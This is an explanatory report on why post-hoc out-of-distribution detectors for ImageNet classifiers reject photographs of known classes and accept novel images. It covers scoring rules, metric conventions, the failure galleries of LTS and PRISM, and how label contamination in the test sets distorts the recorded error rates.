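# Why ImageNet out-of-distribution detectors reject clean images of known classes and accept novel images

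## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what are its two errors?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model belongs to none of the categories the model learned in training. An ordinary image classifier computes a score for every class on its list and returns the class with the highest score, even when the photograph shows something outside the list. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a network trained to recognise certain skin lesions that then receives, in a clinic, a picture of a different skin condition or of healthy skin. A detector is an extra step that uses the classifier's outputs, or the numbers inside it, to decide whether to accept its answer.

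Much of the research on this problem uses one classification task, ImageNet-1k. The dataset has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes, such as tench (a freshwater fish) or toilet tissue. A photograph is in-distribution, or known, if it shows at least one of these classes, and out-of-distribution, or novel, if it shows none. The detectors discussed here are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained network without retraining it. This makes them easy to add, but they can use only what the network learned while being trained to classify photographs into the 1,000 classes.

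Such a detector can make two errors. In a false rejection, it flags a photograph of a known class as novel, and so discards a label that may well have been right or sends a usable picture to a person for checking. In a false acceptance, it passes a photograph of a novel class as known, and the classifier's label is certain to be wrong because the correct class is not on its list.

An image counts as known if it shows a class the network was trained on, whatever the image's style or quality. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) separates semantic shift, where the image shows a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the class is the same but its presentation changes, for instance from a photograph to a cartoon. Only semantic shift makes an image novel. A blurry dog is still a dog, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023)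 put it in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and a detector that flags it as novel has made a false rejection. Their benchmark, a standard one in the field, has a "full-spectrum" test whose known images also include corrupted images (15 types of corruption at five severities), images in other artistic styles, and a new sample of photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Most published results come from the narrower standard test, in which every known image is an ordinary validation photograph.

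### From photograph to score

A classifier of this kind has two parts. In ResNet-50, the convolutional network on which most ImageNet comparisons run, a long stack of layers turns the photograph into a vector $a$ of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features. A single final layer then turns those features into 1,000 logits, one raw score per class. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, write this last step as

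$$z = W a + b,$$

where each row of the matrix $W$ holds one class's weights and $b$ holds a constant for each class. The softmax function makes the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. With its standard weights, ResNet-50 predicts the labelled class for 76.18% of the validation photographs. A detector decides only whether a photograph shows one of the 1,000 classes, so it should accept the misclassified photographs too, because they are still known images.

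Detectors differ in which of these numbers they use. By the usual convention a high score means "known" and a low one "novel". The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline:

$$s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k.$$

MSP relies on a network's tendency to spread its probability more evenly across classes when an image is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the top probability can still be high for meaningless input. When they fed random noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits, it was 91%. MSP was usable because novel inputs scored lower on average than correctly classified ones, even where both scored high.

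The softmax discards something on the way, namely the overall level of the logits. Suppose there were three classes, and one photograph had logits of 10, 5 and 5 while another had 5, 0 and 0. Both get an MSP of 0.987, since the gaps are equal, although the first photograph produced a much stronger response. Two other scores keep the level. The maximum logit is simply

$$s_{\text{max}} = \max_k z_k,$$

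which gives 10 for the first photograph and 5 for the second. The energy score adds up the evidence for all classes on an exponential scale:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{z_k/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a temperature. When $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy. The energy always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log 1000$, about 6.9, and is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates. Some papers define the energy with the opposite sign. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024), for example, puts a minus in front, so low values mean "known".

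The remaining scores skip the logits and measure distance among the penultimate features. For the Mahalanobis score, as Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, set it out, one first runs the training images through the network and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of every class. One then computes a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how features scatter around the mean of their own class. A new image gets the score

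$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \,(a-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu_c),$$

the negative of its squared distance to the nearest class mean. The inverse covariance weights the directions: a deviation counts heavily where training features hardly vary and lightly where they vary a great deal. A later variant, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to length one.

Nearest-neighbour distance does without means and covariances. It keeps the training features themselves, usually also rescaled to length one, and looks up the $k$-th closest of them:

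$$s_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert \hat a - \hat a_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \hat a = a / \lVert a \rVert_2.$$

An image whose features fall in a well-populated region scores high, wherever that region lies relative to the class means.

Many recent detectors add activation shaping, which means clipping, pruning or rescaling features or logits before computing one of these scores, usually the energy. For instance, ReAct caps unusually large activations, and SCALE multiplies the whole feature vector by a factor specific to the image.

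These scores measure novelty only indirectly. Li and colleagues point out that a score built on logits measures how undecided the network is among the known labels, and that a score built on features measures how far an image lies from the training features. Both often go along with novelty, which is why the scores work as well as they do. But a photograph of a known class can be hard to label, and a novel object's features can fall within a known cluster. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every benchmark they used, and a score that does well on one network can fail on another.

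### The threshold, and what the usual metrics count

The detector accepts an image $x$ if its score $s(x)$ is above a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. For a given network and score, the threshold is the only setting to adjust. Raising it makes the detector accept fewer novel images but reject more images of known classes.

The standard method sets the threshold $\tau$ using only known images, so that 95% of the known test photographs pass. The share of novel images that also pass is called FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, and lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), an early paper in the field, reported that its method cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on a network trained on small images.

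The other common metric, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of known images accepted against the share of novel ones accepted as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the area under it as the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores above a randomly chosen novel one. Chance gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. On ResNet-50, MSP reaches 76.02% against the harder novel images in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, so the novel image gets the higher score in roughly one pair out of four. Energy and the maximum logit do about as well, at 75.89% and 76.46%.

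AUROC is a poor guide to how a detector performs at any particular threshold. An AUROC of 100% guarantees only that at least one threshold separates the two groups, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note, and the gap between the groups may be very narrow. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that the metric is not ideal when one group is much rarer than the other, which is normally the case when a detector is in use.

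In most of this literature, known images are the positives, so a false positive is a novel image taken for a known one, and a false negative is a known image taken for a novel one. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define the terms this way. A newcomer would expect the reverse, because in medicine or fraud detection the "positive" is the thing one is looking for. Zhang and colleagues do treat novel images as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of known images that the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of the novel ones.

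AUROC is the same whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution images are the positive class, because swapping the labels and flipping the sign of the score doesn't change how often a positive ranks above a negative. FPR@95 depends on which class is positive, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observed that papers using the two conventions publish different metrics under the same name. In their example with simulated scores, a detector with an AUROC of 84.68% had an FPR@95 of 46.34% under one convention and 80.14% under the other.

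Opposite definitions of FPR@95 probably explain a gap between two published results. Djurisic and colleagues report the energy score's performance on ResNet-50 in two tables, with plant photographs as the novel images. The tables take their figures from different earlier papers. The AUROC is nearly the same in both, 90.63% and 89.95%, but FPR@95 is 31.33% in one and 55.72% in the other. The lower FPR@95 comes from Xu and colleagues, who followed the OpenOOD benchmark. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses the terms "false rejection" and "false acceptance", and uses FPR@95 to mean the share of novel images accepted when 95% of known images are accepted.

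That version is practical because its threshold depends only on known images. An engineer can set the threshold before any novel image turns up, and it stays the same across novel test sets. Under the opposite convention, the threshold changes with each test set, but a deployed system has to use a single threshold, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues stress.

Fixing the pass rate at 95% also fixes the false rejection rate at 5%, so every detector rejects 2,500 of the 50,000 validation photographs. A better scoring function lowers FPR@95, but it can only change which 2,500 known photographs are rejected. FPR@95 therefore compares detectors only on false acceptances.

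### The test sets, and what "near" and "far" mean

Images of known classes nearly always come from the ImageNet-1k validation set. Novel images come from a few collections, and results depend heavily on which collection is used. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large transformer and the most accurate of their eight supervised classifiers. The last column below gives the lowest FPR@95 any detector achieved on each collection.

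| Test set | Images | What it holds | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | Varied photographs from the Open Images collection | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | Novel classes, with every image checked by hand | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | Novel images that a ResNet-50 confidently put in a known class | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | Classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger parent collection, with every image checked | 18.8% |
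| Textures | 5,640 | Surfaces and patterns | 21.2% |
| Places | 10,000 | Scenes | 25.3% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 further classes from ImageNet-21k | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | Mislabelled validation photographs that show no known class | 65.0% |

Many papers also use SUN, another collection of scenes, usually together with iNaturalist, Places and Textures. Several of the sets mistakenly contain objects from known classes, which inflates the recorded error.

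Researchers sort these sets into near-OOD, novel images that resemble known classes (such as a dog breed missing from the list), and far-OOD, novel images that are plainly different (such as a close-up of woven cloth). With 1,000 varied classes, the line is hard to draw by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well detectors performed on them. They called the difficult sets near (SSB-hard and NINCO) and the easier ones far (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). On ResNet-50, ASH (activation shaping), which prunes small activations and enlarges the rest, reaches an AUROC of 95.74% on the far group and 78.17% on the near group.

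The near/far grouping is based on difficulty, so it cannot be used as evidence that resemblance causes the difficulty. The grouping also may not hold for other networks. For EVA02-L, the far set Textures has a higher FPR@95 than the near set NINCO, although known objects in the Textures images may account for part of the difference.

The sets differ from the validation photographs in source as well as class, and Rozumnyi and colleagues caution that a detector may pick up on the resulting covariate shift. It would then score well by detecting a different style of photograph rather than a new kind of object. Their own set avoids this by drawing its novel images from the validation set, and it is by far the hardest in the table.

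### Ten thousand photographs

The fixed 5% of known images that the detector rejects matters more in use, where novel images are often rare, than in a benchmark, where they may be about as numerous as known ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 (1%) are novel. It runs EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++, the pairing that gave the 16.9% for NINCO in the table, at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

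The detector rejects about 83 of the 100 novel photographs and accepts the other 17. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 known photographs, which is 495. Roughly six in seven of its 578 rejections are therefore false alarms.

This is a favourable case because it uses a strong network and the best of 21 scores, chosen after the results were known. It also assumes that the service's photographs of known classes score like the validation set, and blurred or badly lit ones could well cause more false alarms. A better FPR@95 would hardly help. If it fell to zero and the threshold stayed the same, the detector would catch 17 more novel photographs but still raise 495 false alarms, so five in every six alarms would be false.

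The proportion of novel images matters far more. If one in ten images were novel, the same detector would catch 831 novel images and wrongly reject 450 known ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong.

The operator can lower the threshold. A threshold that passes 99% of known photographs would reject only 99 of the 9,900, but it would also let more novel ones through. FPR@95 doesn't show how many more, because it is a single point on the curve. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two errors separately.

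When papers examine individual mistakes at all, they mostly examine accepted novel images, the same error that the metric emphasizes. Krumpl and colleagues, for instance, analyse their false positives, which is their term for accepted novel images, and trace many of them to fine-grained resemblance or to known objects in the test sets. Papers seldom give the same attention to rejected photographs of known classes. One exception is Djurisic and colleagues' gallery of failures, which shows rejected ImageNet photographs next to accepted novel ones for ResNet-50 and two transformer networks.

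## What do the mistaken images look like?

The gallery by Djurisic and colleagues shows the mistakes of their own detector, Logit Scaling (LTS). For each of three networks, ResNet-50 and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, it has one row of photographs of known classes that LTS rejected and four rows of novel images that LTS accepted. The scoring rule affects which images appear in these rows.

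### How LTS scores an image

LTS is a form of activation shaping that leaves the features as they are and rescales the logits. It adds up all the features of an image, divides by the sum of the largest few, and squares the result:

$$S = \left(\frac{\sum_{i} a_i}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } p\%} a_i}\right)^{2}.$$

The default value of $p$ is 5%, which on ResNet-50 means the largest 102 of the 2,048 features. LTS then multiplies every logit by $S$ before computing the energy score:

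$$s_{\text{LTS}} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{1000} e^{S z_k}.$$

In a toy network with four features, the top quarter is a single feature, which here stands in for the top 5%. An image with features (4, 1, 0, 0) has a total of 5 and a largest feature of 4, so $S = (5/4)^2 \approx 1.56$. An image with features (4, 3, 3, 2) has a total of 12 and the same largest feature, so $S = (12/4)^2 = 9$. If both images have a top logit of 10 and their other logits are much lower, their scores are about 15.6 and 90. The second image would still score higher if its top logit were only 5, because $9 \times 5 = 45$.

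An image that activates few features therefore scores low, even if the classifier is confident about its class. Doubling every feature leaves $S$ unchanged, so the factor depends only on how widely the activation is spread. On ResNet-50, whose features are never negative, $S$ can range from 1, when the top 5% of features hold all activation, to about 400, when all features are equal.

Djurisic and colleagues based the rule on two earlier findings. The ReAct paper found that novel images often produce a few abnormally large activations. The ASH paper, also by Djurisic's group, showed that a network still classifies well without up to 90% of its activations, dropping the smallest first, which suggested that the largest ones carry most of the useful information.

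The paper does not test whether this rule leads LTS to reject plain photographs, and it reports neither $S$ nor the number of active features for the photographs in its galleries. A mug on a white table may give the network few patterns to respond to. Its activation would then be concentrated in a few features, $S$ would be small, and LTS would reject the image. But a plain picture could also activate many features weakly, which would make $S$ large.

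Low logits can also cause a rejection. According to the paper, a network that cannot separate certain known classes tends to give them low logits, so any detector based on the energy score may reject a photograph of one of those classes as novel. This could happen to a cluttered photograph as easily as to a plain one.

Because the two transformers' penultimate features can be negative, all negative features are set to zero before $S$ is computed. This step was found to improve detection, but it means that $S$ describes only the positive part of these networks' features.

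### The galleries for three networks

The table gives the authors' own descriptions of the images, slightly condensed.

| Network | Rejected known photographs | Accepted novel images | Authors' explanation for the acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Low-texture scenes or atypical visual features | From iNaturalist, NINCO, Textures and OpenImage-O | Strong visual or semantic similarity to natural ImageNet classes, or only a subtle change of domain |
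| ViT-B/16 | Simple, plain backgrounds | From iNaturalist, SUN, Textures and Places | Visual similarity to known images |
| Swin-B | Mostly clean, varied images with minimal context or abstract visual features | Tree bark, flowers and textures (iNaturalist), natural landscapes (SUN), highly regular patterns (Textures), natural and man-made scenes (Places) | Similar structure, colour or composition |

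The descriptions of the rejected photographs sound similar but refer to different properties. A low-texture scene has little surface pattern anywhere. A plain background can appear behind a highly textured object, such as a zebra against a white wall. "Minimal context" means that little around the object suggests what it is, which is also true of a tight close-up of textured tree bark. A detector could respond to one of these properties and not the others.

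Two of the descriptions also cover images that may not be plain. "Atypical visual features" could include an unusual pose or a rare variety of the object. The Swin-B photographs are "varied" as well as clean, so they are harder to group as a single type.

The authors always explain the accepted novel images by their resemblance to known images, but they use the idea loosely. It covers similar meaning, as between two related animals, and similar colour or layout. They also list texture bias among the typical challenges, though the galleries alone cannot show that texture caused any particular error.

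Resemblance explains less on the transformers than on ResNet-50, because LTS accepts on average 57% of the novel images on ViT-B/16 and 64% on Swin-B, compared with 20% on ResNet-50. When a detector accepts most of a test set, a row of accepted images is close to a sample of the whole set. The landscapes and regular patterns in the Swin-B gallery may be just what SUN and Textures contain. Evidence for resemblance would have to show that the rejected landscapes look less like ImageNet photographs than the accepted ones do.

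The galleries also do not allow a clean comparison between networks. The ResNet-50 gallery draws on NINCO and OpenImage-O, while the transformer galleries draw on SUN and Places, so part of the difference between the accepted images comes from the choice of test sets. The rejected photographs all come from ImageNet, but the galleries do not track individual photographs across networks, so it is unclear whether the three networks reject the same ones.

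### The most confident false acceptances

Krumpl and colleagues studied false acceptances more systematically, using their own detector, PRISM. PRISM combines features from several depths of the network, whereas LTS uses only the last. It finds the 512 directions in which the training images vary most. For a new image, it then multiplies the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean within those directions by the squared length of the component outside them. The score is the negative of this product, so an image looks known if either quantity is close to zero.

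The authors examined novel images from SSB-hard, Textures and NINCO to which PRISM gave especially high scores. Below each one they printed two ImageNet photographs from the class whose mean was nearest. Their examples include the following.

| Test set | Label of the novel image | Nearest known class |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Cruise liner | Ocean liner |
| SSB-hard | Hot air balloon | Balloon |
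| SSB-hard | Touch football | Football helmet |
| SSB-hard | Black olives | Pizza |
| Textures | Striped | Zebra |
| Textures | Freckled | Banana |
| NINCO | Waffles | Waffle iron |
| NINCO | Hippopus (a giant clam) | Snorkel |
| NINCO | Glass of milk | Ice lolly |

Several of these are probably not errors. The photograph labelled "black olives" shows an ordinary pizza, and the clam photograph has a snorkel in the background, so both contain a known class. Cruise liners and ocean liners are hard to tell apart, even by name. Krumpl and colleagues cite *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, as finding that SSB-hard and Textures overlap substantially with known classes.

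The glass of milk looks like a real error. The picture mainly shows a child drinking, with the glass taking up little of it, and the paper compares the scene to a child eating an ice lolly. Both photographs show a child making a similar gesture. It is less clear whether the waffles are an error. The paper treats them as close to an overlap, but a waffle is not a waffle iron, so a picture of waffles alone is novel by the definition used here. Training photographs of waffle irons probably often contain waffles, so the network could have learned to treat waffles as evidence of a waffle iron.

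Striped and freckled images raise a different problem because the Textures set labels the pattern rather than the object. A "striped" image might show the coat of a zebra, a known class that PRISM was right to accept, or it might show striped cloth, a novel object that PRISM accepted because of its surface. Someone has to look at each picture to tell which it is.

Choosing the most confident acceptances is a clearer selection rule than Djurisic and colleagues give, but it also favours resemblance to known classes as the explanation for the mistakes. PRISM's score is partly a distance to the nearest known class, so the highest-scoring novel images tend to be those whose features lie closest to such a class, and we should expect them often to look like it. Images that only just pass the threshold could look quite different. The layout may add to the effect, because readers who see a novel image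 above two photographs of the nearest class will naturally look for similarities.

PRISM also performs far better on some of these test sets than on others. On ResNet-50, its AUROC is 97.78% for Textures and 68.82% for SSB-hard. A confident mistake is therefore unusual on Textures but one of very many errors on SSB-hard.

Krumpl and colleagues show no rejected photographs of known classes, but they report a result relevant to plain images from a surgical-video task in which most classes concern instruments. Detectors tended to accept novel images with little or no sign of an instrument as members of the broad "no instrument" class. ImageNet-1k has no class for pictures with little in them, so a sparse photograph might be accepted in the surgical task and rejected on ImageNet, although nobody appears to have tested this.

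### Earlier galleries on smaller images

*Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows similar failures on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes. The rejected known images often had heavy shadows and, according to the paper, "lack semantic information". Some accepted novel images showed categories similar to the known ones, such as cars and ships, and others had similar colours. Cars and ships are CIFAR-10 categories, so some of those acceptances were probably correct.

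The resemblance to the LTS galleries is suggestive, but the detector works differently. Yang and colleagues add noise to an image's features, use a diffusion model to reconstruct them, and reject the image if the reconstruction is poor. The model may reconstruct a shadowed picture's features badly for reasons unrelated to a classifier's logits.

*Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) shows examples of mistakes from a ResNet-34 trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The rejected known images seemed to show several classes at once or no clear class. The paper suggests that the novel images were accepted because their shapes and textures were very different from those in the training data. Other papers attribute the same kind of error to similarity instead. If an accepted image can count as evidence for either explanation, looking at it does little to decide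 between them.

### How much the examples can support

At the standard threshold, the detector rejects 2,500 validation photographs, and each LTS gallery shows one row of them. LTS on ResNet-50 also accepts about 940 of the 10,000 iNaturalist images, and the gallery shows one row of those. Djurisic and colleagues call the images shown "the most common failure cases" but give no counts and do not explain how they sorted the failures or picked the examples. They also qualify the reasons they offer with "often", "mostly" and "likely".

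The main thing missing is a comparison with known photographs that the detector accepted. ImageNet contains many pictures of single objects on plain backgrounds, so the detector would reject some of them even if plainness made no difference. The comparison would show whether plain photographs are more common among the rejected images than in the validation set as a whole.

Readers can learn little from a single row, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 10,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs have plain backgrounds and that the detector rejects 10% of them, twice the overall rate. It would reject 1,000 plain photographs and 1,500 of the other 40,000, a rate of 3.75%. Plainness would be a real risk factor, yet most rejected photographs would not be plain, and 90% of the plain ones would pass. A row chosen to illustrate plainness would look the same if plainness had no effect.

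Some of the rejected photographs may also have wrong labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected mislabelled validation images, including one of a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool". A reader could easily describe this image as a low-texture scene, but a detector would be right to reject it.

### Measurements that exist, and the data for a better one

No published study appears to have measured how plain, textured or cluttered the rejected ImageNet photographs are compared with the accepted ones. The closest result concerns whether the classifier labelled the images correctly. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, a score based on the size of the network's gradients. MSP's FPR@95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when all the validation images were counted as known, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones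 were.

The two comparisons use the same scores but different thresholds. Leaving out the misclassified photographs removes many of the lowest MSP scores, so the threshold that accepts 95% of the remaining photographs is higher and fewer novel images pass. The reversal suggests that misclassified photographs make up a large part of what MSP rejects. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 11,900 validation photographs, far more than the 2,500 that are rejected. Clean photographs that the network labels correctly may therefore be unusual among MSP's rejections, though the result does not show how unusual, and the same need not be true of LTS. Djurisic and colleagues do not discuss how many of their rejected photographs the network also misclassified.

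*ImageNet-X* (2022) already provides the data for a visual profile. Its human annotations describe how each validation image differs from typical images of its class, including in pose, background, pattern, colour and size. A researcher could run a detector on the validation set and count how often each factor occurs among the rejected and accepted photographs. This would be a good test of whether detectors reject atypical images, but a weaker test of whether they reject plain ones, because the annotations compare an image with its own class. If most photographs of a class have a white background, a white background would not be annotated as a difference.

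*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes human ratings of how textured the objects in each of the 1,000 classes are. One could use these ratings to compare false rejection rates between the smoothest and most textured classes, but they apply to whole classes, so they would miss a plain photograph of a usually textured object. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) groups individual validation images by texture, such as checkered or scaly, but studies the classifier's accuracy and confidence rather than a detector's rejections.

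A more closely matched comparison comes from *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), which also uses the name ImageNet-X for one of its datasets. Its examples pair ordinary ImageNet photographs with corrupted images of the same classes, and the corrupted ones score significantly lower. The LTS galleries don't control for class in this way. But the models were trained on images together with text, and the comparison concerns image quality, so it does not explain why a detector would reject a clean photograph.

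On CIFAR-10, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) measures visual complexity by the size of each image as a compressed PNG file, which is small for smooth pictures and large for busy ones. It plots several detection scores against this size, and all except the paper's own depend strongly on it. The same plot would be easy to make for an ImageNet classifier, with the rejected photographs marked.

Some neural networks score simple images as the most familiar, so it is hard to guess whether a detector will reject plain or cluttered images more often. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) used five kinds of model to estimate how probable each CIFAR-10 test image was. All five gave higher values to smooth, clean images than to busy, textured ones. Three of the models kept this order even after retraining on only the 10% of training images with the lowest estimated probability. A detector built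 on these estimates would reject cluttered photographs first, the opposite of what the LTS galleries suggest. If ImageNet detectors do reject plain photographs more often, the cause must be something that not all neural networks share, such as training to tell classes apart or the way a particular score uses the features.

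## How many of the recorded errors are real errors?

A benchmark records an error whenever a detector's decision disagrees with the test image's label, but some labels are wrong. A large share of the recorded false acceptances come from images in the novel collections that contain known objects. Novel images in the validation set probably account for a much smaller share of the recorded false rejections.

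### Known objects in the novel collections

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein looked through about 400 random images from each of the common test sets and counted those that contained an object from one of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out images they could not decide on, at most 6.7% of any sample. They then removed every image with a known object to get a cleaned sample of each set.

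Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran EVA02-L with their 21 detectors on both the full collections and the cleaned samples. The table shows the lowest error rates they obtained next to the share of known objects that the audit found.

| Test set | Images with known objects | Lowest FPR@95, full set | Lowest FPR@95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
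| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Cleaning lowers the rate on all eleven sets, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so the rates for individual sets are imprecise. The 9.2% on Places, for example, is 14 images out of 153.

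Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein distinguish two ways known objects get into these sets. In categorical contamination, a whole class of the novel collection is the same as a known class or a subtype of it. For example, Places has a class of hayfields, while ImageNet-1k has a class for hay. The largest group in Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, is fungi, and ImageNet-1k has a class for mushrooms. In incidental contamination, the main subject is novel but the picture also contains a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky or a plate in a photograph of a table knife.

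Comparing lists of class names finds only some of the overlaps between these collections and the known classes. Several of the collections come from ImageNet-21k, which takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. A curator can delete everything above or below a known class in that tree and still miss overlaps. For example, the class "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, but it mostly shows German shepherds, which are a known class. Pictures can also contain incidental objects that don't appear in the class names, so someone has to look at every picture.

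Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on Textures both before and after cleaning, so we can estimate how many of its recorded errors were real. Of 1,000 Textures images, about 256 contain a known object and 744 do not. The detector accepts 212 images in all, including 72 (9.7%) of the 744. The other 140 show a known class, so only about a third of the recorded false acceptances are real errors. The same calculation gives roughly half for ImageNet-O and ImageNet-1k-OOD.

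The detector also made errors that the benchmark counts as successes. It accepted 140 of the 256 images with a known object and rejected the other 116, or 45%, at a threshold that rejects 5% of validation photographs. Those 116 are false rejections under the definition of "known" used here. In many of them, the known object may be small or off to one side, and training a classifier to name one object per photograph does little to make it respond to such objects.

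### Why contamination penalises stronger networks

A network that recognises more known objects will accept more of the contaminated images. Suppose a test set has 60 novel images and 40 contaminated ones, which contain a known object, and two networks each wrongly accept 10 of the 60. If the stronger network also recognises 36 of the 40 known objects and the weaker one only 12, their recorded false acceptance rates are 46% and 22%. The stronger network's recorded rate is about twice as high, although both networks make the same number of real errors.

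*In or Out?* illustrates this with photographs that a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 scored differently. One shows a flying fox, a novel animal, with oranges in the background. The transformer confidently predicted "orange", a known class that is in the picture, and this counted as a false acceptance. ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its probability was below the threshold, so the result counted as a correct rejection.

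These photographs were chosen to illustrate the point, but the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. The lowest FPR@95, averaged over the eleven full sets, is about 57% for ResNet-50 and 23% for EVA02-L. On the cleaned samples pooled into one set, it is 51.6% for ResNet-50 and 12.2% for EVA02-L. Cleaning removes nearly half of EVA02-L's recorded error and less than a tenth of ResNet-50's. The comparison is imperfect because the pooled set contains more images from the easier collections, but that should have lowered the error of both networks.

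Contamination also hides differences between detectors on the same network. With one vision transformer, MSP and the Mahalanobis score had error rates of 59.5% and 58.3% on the Places sample before cleaning, and 39.9% and 32.0% after, so the gap grew from about one point to eight. On Species, the auditors found known objects in more than 85% of the images that a strong detector was recorded as falsely accepting.

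Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to avoid the problem. They chose 64 novel classes and inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five guesses to remind them of known classes they might overlook. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, and any they could not decide on. They also excluded the Sumatran orangutan because "orangutan" is one of the names of a known class, even though that class's Latin name refers only to the Bornean species.

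Real errors remain after this checking. The best detector in the NINCO study accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the known class "sea lion". The audit changes how large the problem appears on the older collections, and any claim that rests on Places or Textures needs checking against cleaned images.

### Validation photographs with the wrong label

Researchers questioned ImageNet's labels before those studying out-of-distribution detection took an interest in them. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of top classifiers and found that nearly half were not mistakes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, also described overlapping class definitions and differences between the training and validation photographs.

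The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven annotators, trained by the research team, went through all 50,000 validation photographs. The original workers were shown a picture with one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it. The new annotators worked in groups of related classes. They first studied the pictures in each class and wrote a definition, then drew a box around every object from a known class that stood out at first sight. Suggestions from several AI models helped them notice objects they might have missed.

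They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, and that a third of the photographs show more than one known class. About 4,150 of the mislabelled photographs still show a known class, so a detector should accept them. For instance, one labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake that has its own class. The other 1,886 mislabelled photographs, or 3.8% of the whole set, show no known class according to the annotators, so a detector would be right to reject them.

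The 3.8% figure is uncertain. The dataset's public page, *ReImageNet*, gives 4.7%, apparently for an earlier version, and reports that a second round of checking is under way. An earlier relabelling of the whole validation set, known as ReaL, left 3,163 photographs (6.3%) without a valid label.

The count also depends on how strictly one defines a class. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rewrite a definition rather than discard pictures. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear, spike" as the seed-bearing part of a cereal plant, but most of the photographs in that class show corn, so the annotators changed the definition to fit them. As a result, more images count as known than under a strict reading of the original names.

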